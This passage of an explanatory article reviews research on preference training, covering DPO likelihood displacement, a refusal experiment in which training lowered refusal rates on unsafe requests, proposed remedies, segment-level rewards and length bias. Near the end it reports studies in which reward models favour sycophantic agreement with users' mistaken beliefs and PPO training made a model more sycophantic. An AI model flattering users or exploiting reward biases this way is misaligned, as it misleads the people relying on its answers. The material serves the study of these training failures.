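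Shapira and colleagues also show that winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee a higher average reward. The learned reward depends on the log-odds of winning, which become extreme when one side almost always loses. Suppose flawed answers beat accurate ones 60% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of comparison, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The flawed answers' average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so the reward model gives accurate answers a higher average reward. A fault that annotators almost never tolerate can therefore affect the average reward out of proportion to how often it appears. This result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the annotators' choices exactly.

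### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO doesn't necessarily make the chosen response more likely. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, and that gap also grows if both responses become less likely and the rejected one falls further. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". The paper describes it as benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

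Their simplest experiment used one prompt and one-word answers. Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. The probability of "Yes", which wasn't in the pair, rose sharply.

The model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, for the text so far, and has another list for each possible next token. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the token's logit. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" list minus the "Never" list. In an invented example with two numbers per list, the first number represents how negative an answer is, the second represents how mild it is, and the "No" list minus the "Never" list is (−1, 2).

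| Token | Negative | Mild | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Never | 3 | −1 | −5 |
| Yes | −2 | 1 | +4 |

"No" and "Never" are both negative, so most of what they have in common cancels out. This leaves a preference for milder, less negative answers, and "Yes" fits that preference better than "No" does.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

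CHES = ⟨H_chosen, H_rejected⟩ − ‖H_chosen‖²

H_chosen is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_rejected is the same sum for the rejected response. The angle brackets denote the multiply-and-add operation above, and ‖H‖² is that operation applied to H and itself. If H_chosen is (3, 1), an H_rejected of (4, 0) gives a score of 2, and an H_rejected of (0, 2) gives −8. The theory predicts more displacement at higher scores.

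The researchers tested this prediction by training models on sets of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. On UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, sets with higher similarity scores always produced larger falls in the chosen responses' probability, and the lowest-scoring sets produced increases. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict displacement.

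The score also tends to rise with the length of the rejected response, because hidden embeddings in current models nearly all point in broadly the same direction. If an annotator prefers B, the pair may score higher just because A is longer.

### Training a model to refuse and getting the opposite

The main experiment used unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues had a model write two responses to each and labeled refusals as better than answers that complied. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model picked the winner. More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. The researchers then trained the models with DPO, solely to make them refuse.

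| Model | Refused before training | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

These figures are for the training requests, and refusals fell by similar amounts on new requests. A label that ranks one refusal above another doesn't favor complying, but training on it lowers the probability of the lower-ranked refusal, and that probability can shift to an answer that complies.

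Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores made the models refuse more often than before. Keeping up to 15% had a similar effect, but keeping more caused refusals to fall again. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen response also prevented this fall, but it increased refusals less than filtering did.

Razin and colleagues point out that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement is probably harmless in many settings. It's hard to predict where the probability goes when responses don't fall into clear categories such as refusing and complying. For the boiling-water pair, it might go to a better answer than either A or B, or to one with different mistakes.

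Kim and colleagues emphasize interference between pairs. When they took one training step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, as their theorem predicts. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely, which they attribute partly to similarities in meaning between responses. Razin and colleagues found that a chosen response can become less likely even when the model trains on just one pair, so interference can't be the only cause. However, their figures cover a full training run rather than one step, and the words they used were very similar.

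### Remedies for displacement

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 change the training method instead of discarding most of the data. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's score by a number slightly below 1, which weakens the push against that response. The paper shows that this generally makes the chosen response more likely than under DPO, but it also narrows the gap between the two. One of its UltraFeedback examples is a pair in which both responses are "Female.", so the label can't reflect any difference between them.

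In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) introduce SquaredPO, a method that lets β vary with each response. If a response's probability falls to half its original value, its β doubles, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference model. They tested SquaredPO on summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's summary to the untrained model's.

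| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline but barely improved on the untrained model. Chosen responses still became less likely, though the drop was smaller than under DPO. The experiments used standard DPO settings that weren't tuned for SquaredPO, so it might do better with other settings.

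*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an earlier analysis that found DPO tends to prioritize lowering the probability of rejected responses. This makes sense, because a log-probability can fall without limit but can't rise above zero. If so, the label could lower the probability of B's correct explanation more than it raises the probability of A's cooking advice.

The newest of these remedies, ComPO, tries to learn from difficult pairs without using the DPO loss on them. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) select pairs whose two responses have similar probabilities under a reference model. They make many small random changes to the final layer of the model being trained, check whether each makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combine the results into an update.

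For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 32.6% with ordinary DPO, 32.9% with the difficult pairs removed, and 35.8% when ComPO then trained the model on 100 of them. Removing the pairs alone made little difference, unlike in the refusal experiment, but Chen and colleagues used a cruder measure of similarity and were trying to improve general answers. On one benchmark, Arena-Hard, ComPO scored lower than DPO for one model (10.5 against 14.4).

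None of these methods identifies which part of a response led to its label. DPO-Shift, for example, would protect some of B's merits but still reinforce A's wrong figure. Avoiding displacement may also conflict with isolating faults. A pair made by correcting one error shows exactly what was wrong, but its two responses are nearly identical. Razin and colleagues' result on edits suggests that similar wording alone doesn't cause displacement, so developers would need to check such pairs with a measure like CHES.

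### Inferring scores for parts from labels on the whole

A reward model can also learn separate scores for parts of a response without any human marks on them. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, first divide each response into short segments. They use the language model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by its entropy:

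entropy = −Σ p log p

The sum covers every possible next token. Within a phrase, the next token is usually easy to predict, so the entropy is low. A new segment starts when the entropy exceeds 1.75, which, with natural logarithms, is the entropy of a choice among about six equally likely tokens.

The reward model gives each segment a score, and the response's score is the average:

e(x, y) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

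T is the number of segments. Yin and colleagues train the model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss on these averages. They chose averaging after looking at their data and say that other datasets may need a different rule.

Averaging doesn't solve the credit problem for any one pair. If A wins, the loss pushes up the scores of all its segments with the same weight, 1/T, including the one with the wrong figure. The model can learn that cooking advice is good and wrong figures are bad only from many other pairs in which similar segments win and lose. A fault that often accompanies a valued quality can therefore get a good score here too, at least early in training. The aggregation rule also matters, because if annotators actually add up merits or apply a veto, the model has to find segment scores whose averages reproduce choices made in another way.

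Yin and colleagues then used the segment scores to train language models with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The table shows results for Phi3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

| Reward during training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.89% | 25.1% |
| One score per response | 27.05% | 31.3% |
| One score per sentence or clause | 25.56% | 32.8% |
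| One score per token | 27.82% | 27.2% |
| One score per segment | 31.05% | 34.0% |
| Segment reward model, but one score per response | 27.15% | 30.9% |

Segment scores did best, and they also beat whole-response scores on two other models. The advantage disappeared when the researchers used the segment reward model to produce one score for the whole response (last row). The gain therefore seems to come from giving the language model feedback at particular points in the text, not from judging the whole response better.

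But the method relies on careful rescaling. Scores tend to vary with a segment's position, so Yin and colleagues adjust them for it. With three simpler rescaling methods, the AlpacaEval result fell to between 17% and 20%, below the 27% for ordinary whole-response scores. How the scores were rescaled mattered more than whether they applied to segments or whole responses.

The paper's main text does not compare the inferred scores with human marks. In its two color-coded examples, the model gives higher scores to key phrases in an explanation of Buddhism and low scores to repeated sentences about earthquakes. The benchmarks don't test the segment scores either, because an AI judge evaluates complete responses. A more direct test would use answers that people had already marked, like those in CH-Wang and colleagues' dataset, and check whether disliked passages get lower scores than liked ones.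 It should include otherwise excellent answers that contain an error, since whole-response labels are most likely to mislead in those cases.

### Side effects in trained models

Comparing models before and after training gives the clearest evidence of a side effect. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, training with one score per response made all three models write longer answers. The last two columns show the percentage-point rise in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

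| Starting model | Characters before | Characters after | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini Instruct | 1,473 | 2,164 | +14.7 | +8.2 |
| Phi3.1-mini | 1,271 | 1,542 | +4.6 | +4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,221 | 2,218 | +11.5 | +4.9 |

Where length grew most, more than half of the apparent improvement disappeared after the adjustment. Training caused the longer answers, but these figures don't show whether the reward model gave higher scores for length itself or for useful detail that takes more words.

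In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied what preference training changes inside a model. They froze two Gemma 2 models and trained a small add-on to strengthen or weaken interpretable features of the models' internal activity. They trained it with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The add-on learned to increase the share of active features related to style and formatting, and to reduce the share related to ideas such as honesty and safety.

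The researchers then switched off some of these adjustments. In the smaller model, removing the changes to style features raised the training loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while removing the changes to honesty and safety features raised it only to 2.63. In the larger model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the honesty and safety changes. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the add-on used style to fit the labels. But the labels came from an AI reward model, so the result doesn't show that human annotators care more about style than honesty. Ordinary training might also make different internal changes.

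The add-on damaged other abilities too. The smaller model's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 53% to 7%, and the larger model's from 76% to zero. Ordinary SimPO training also cut the smaller model's score, to 4%, but a publicly available version of the larger model trained with SimPO scored 78%. Learning from preferences therefore doesn't always cause this damage, which depends on the model and training setup.

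Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, using questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For about 30% to 40% of the prompts, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than responses that corrected the mistake. The researchers then generated several new answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less common on the rest.

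A model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it, so the increase appeared in training as well as in picking the best of several answers. Together, these results support the claim that a biased reward leads to more sycophantic behavior. The experiments started with finished reward models, so the claim that biased annotators lead to a biased reward rests on the paper's theory.

The evidence on confidence is weaker because Hosking and colleagues' findings on assertiveness don't come from a controlled training experiment. To test whether preference training makes a model sound more confident, a developer could train two copies of the same model, one on the original pairs and the other on pairs rewritten so that the chosen and rejected responses sound equally sure. If only the first copy became more assertive, differences in tone between chosen and rejected responses would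 be the likely cause.
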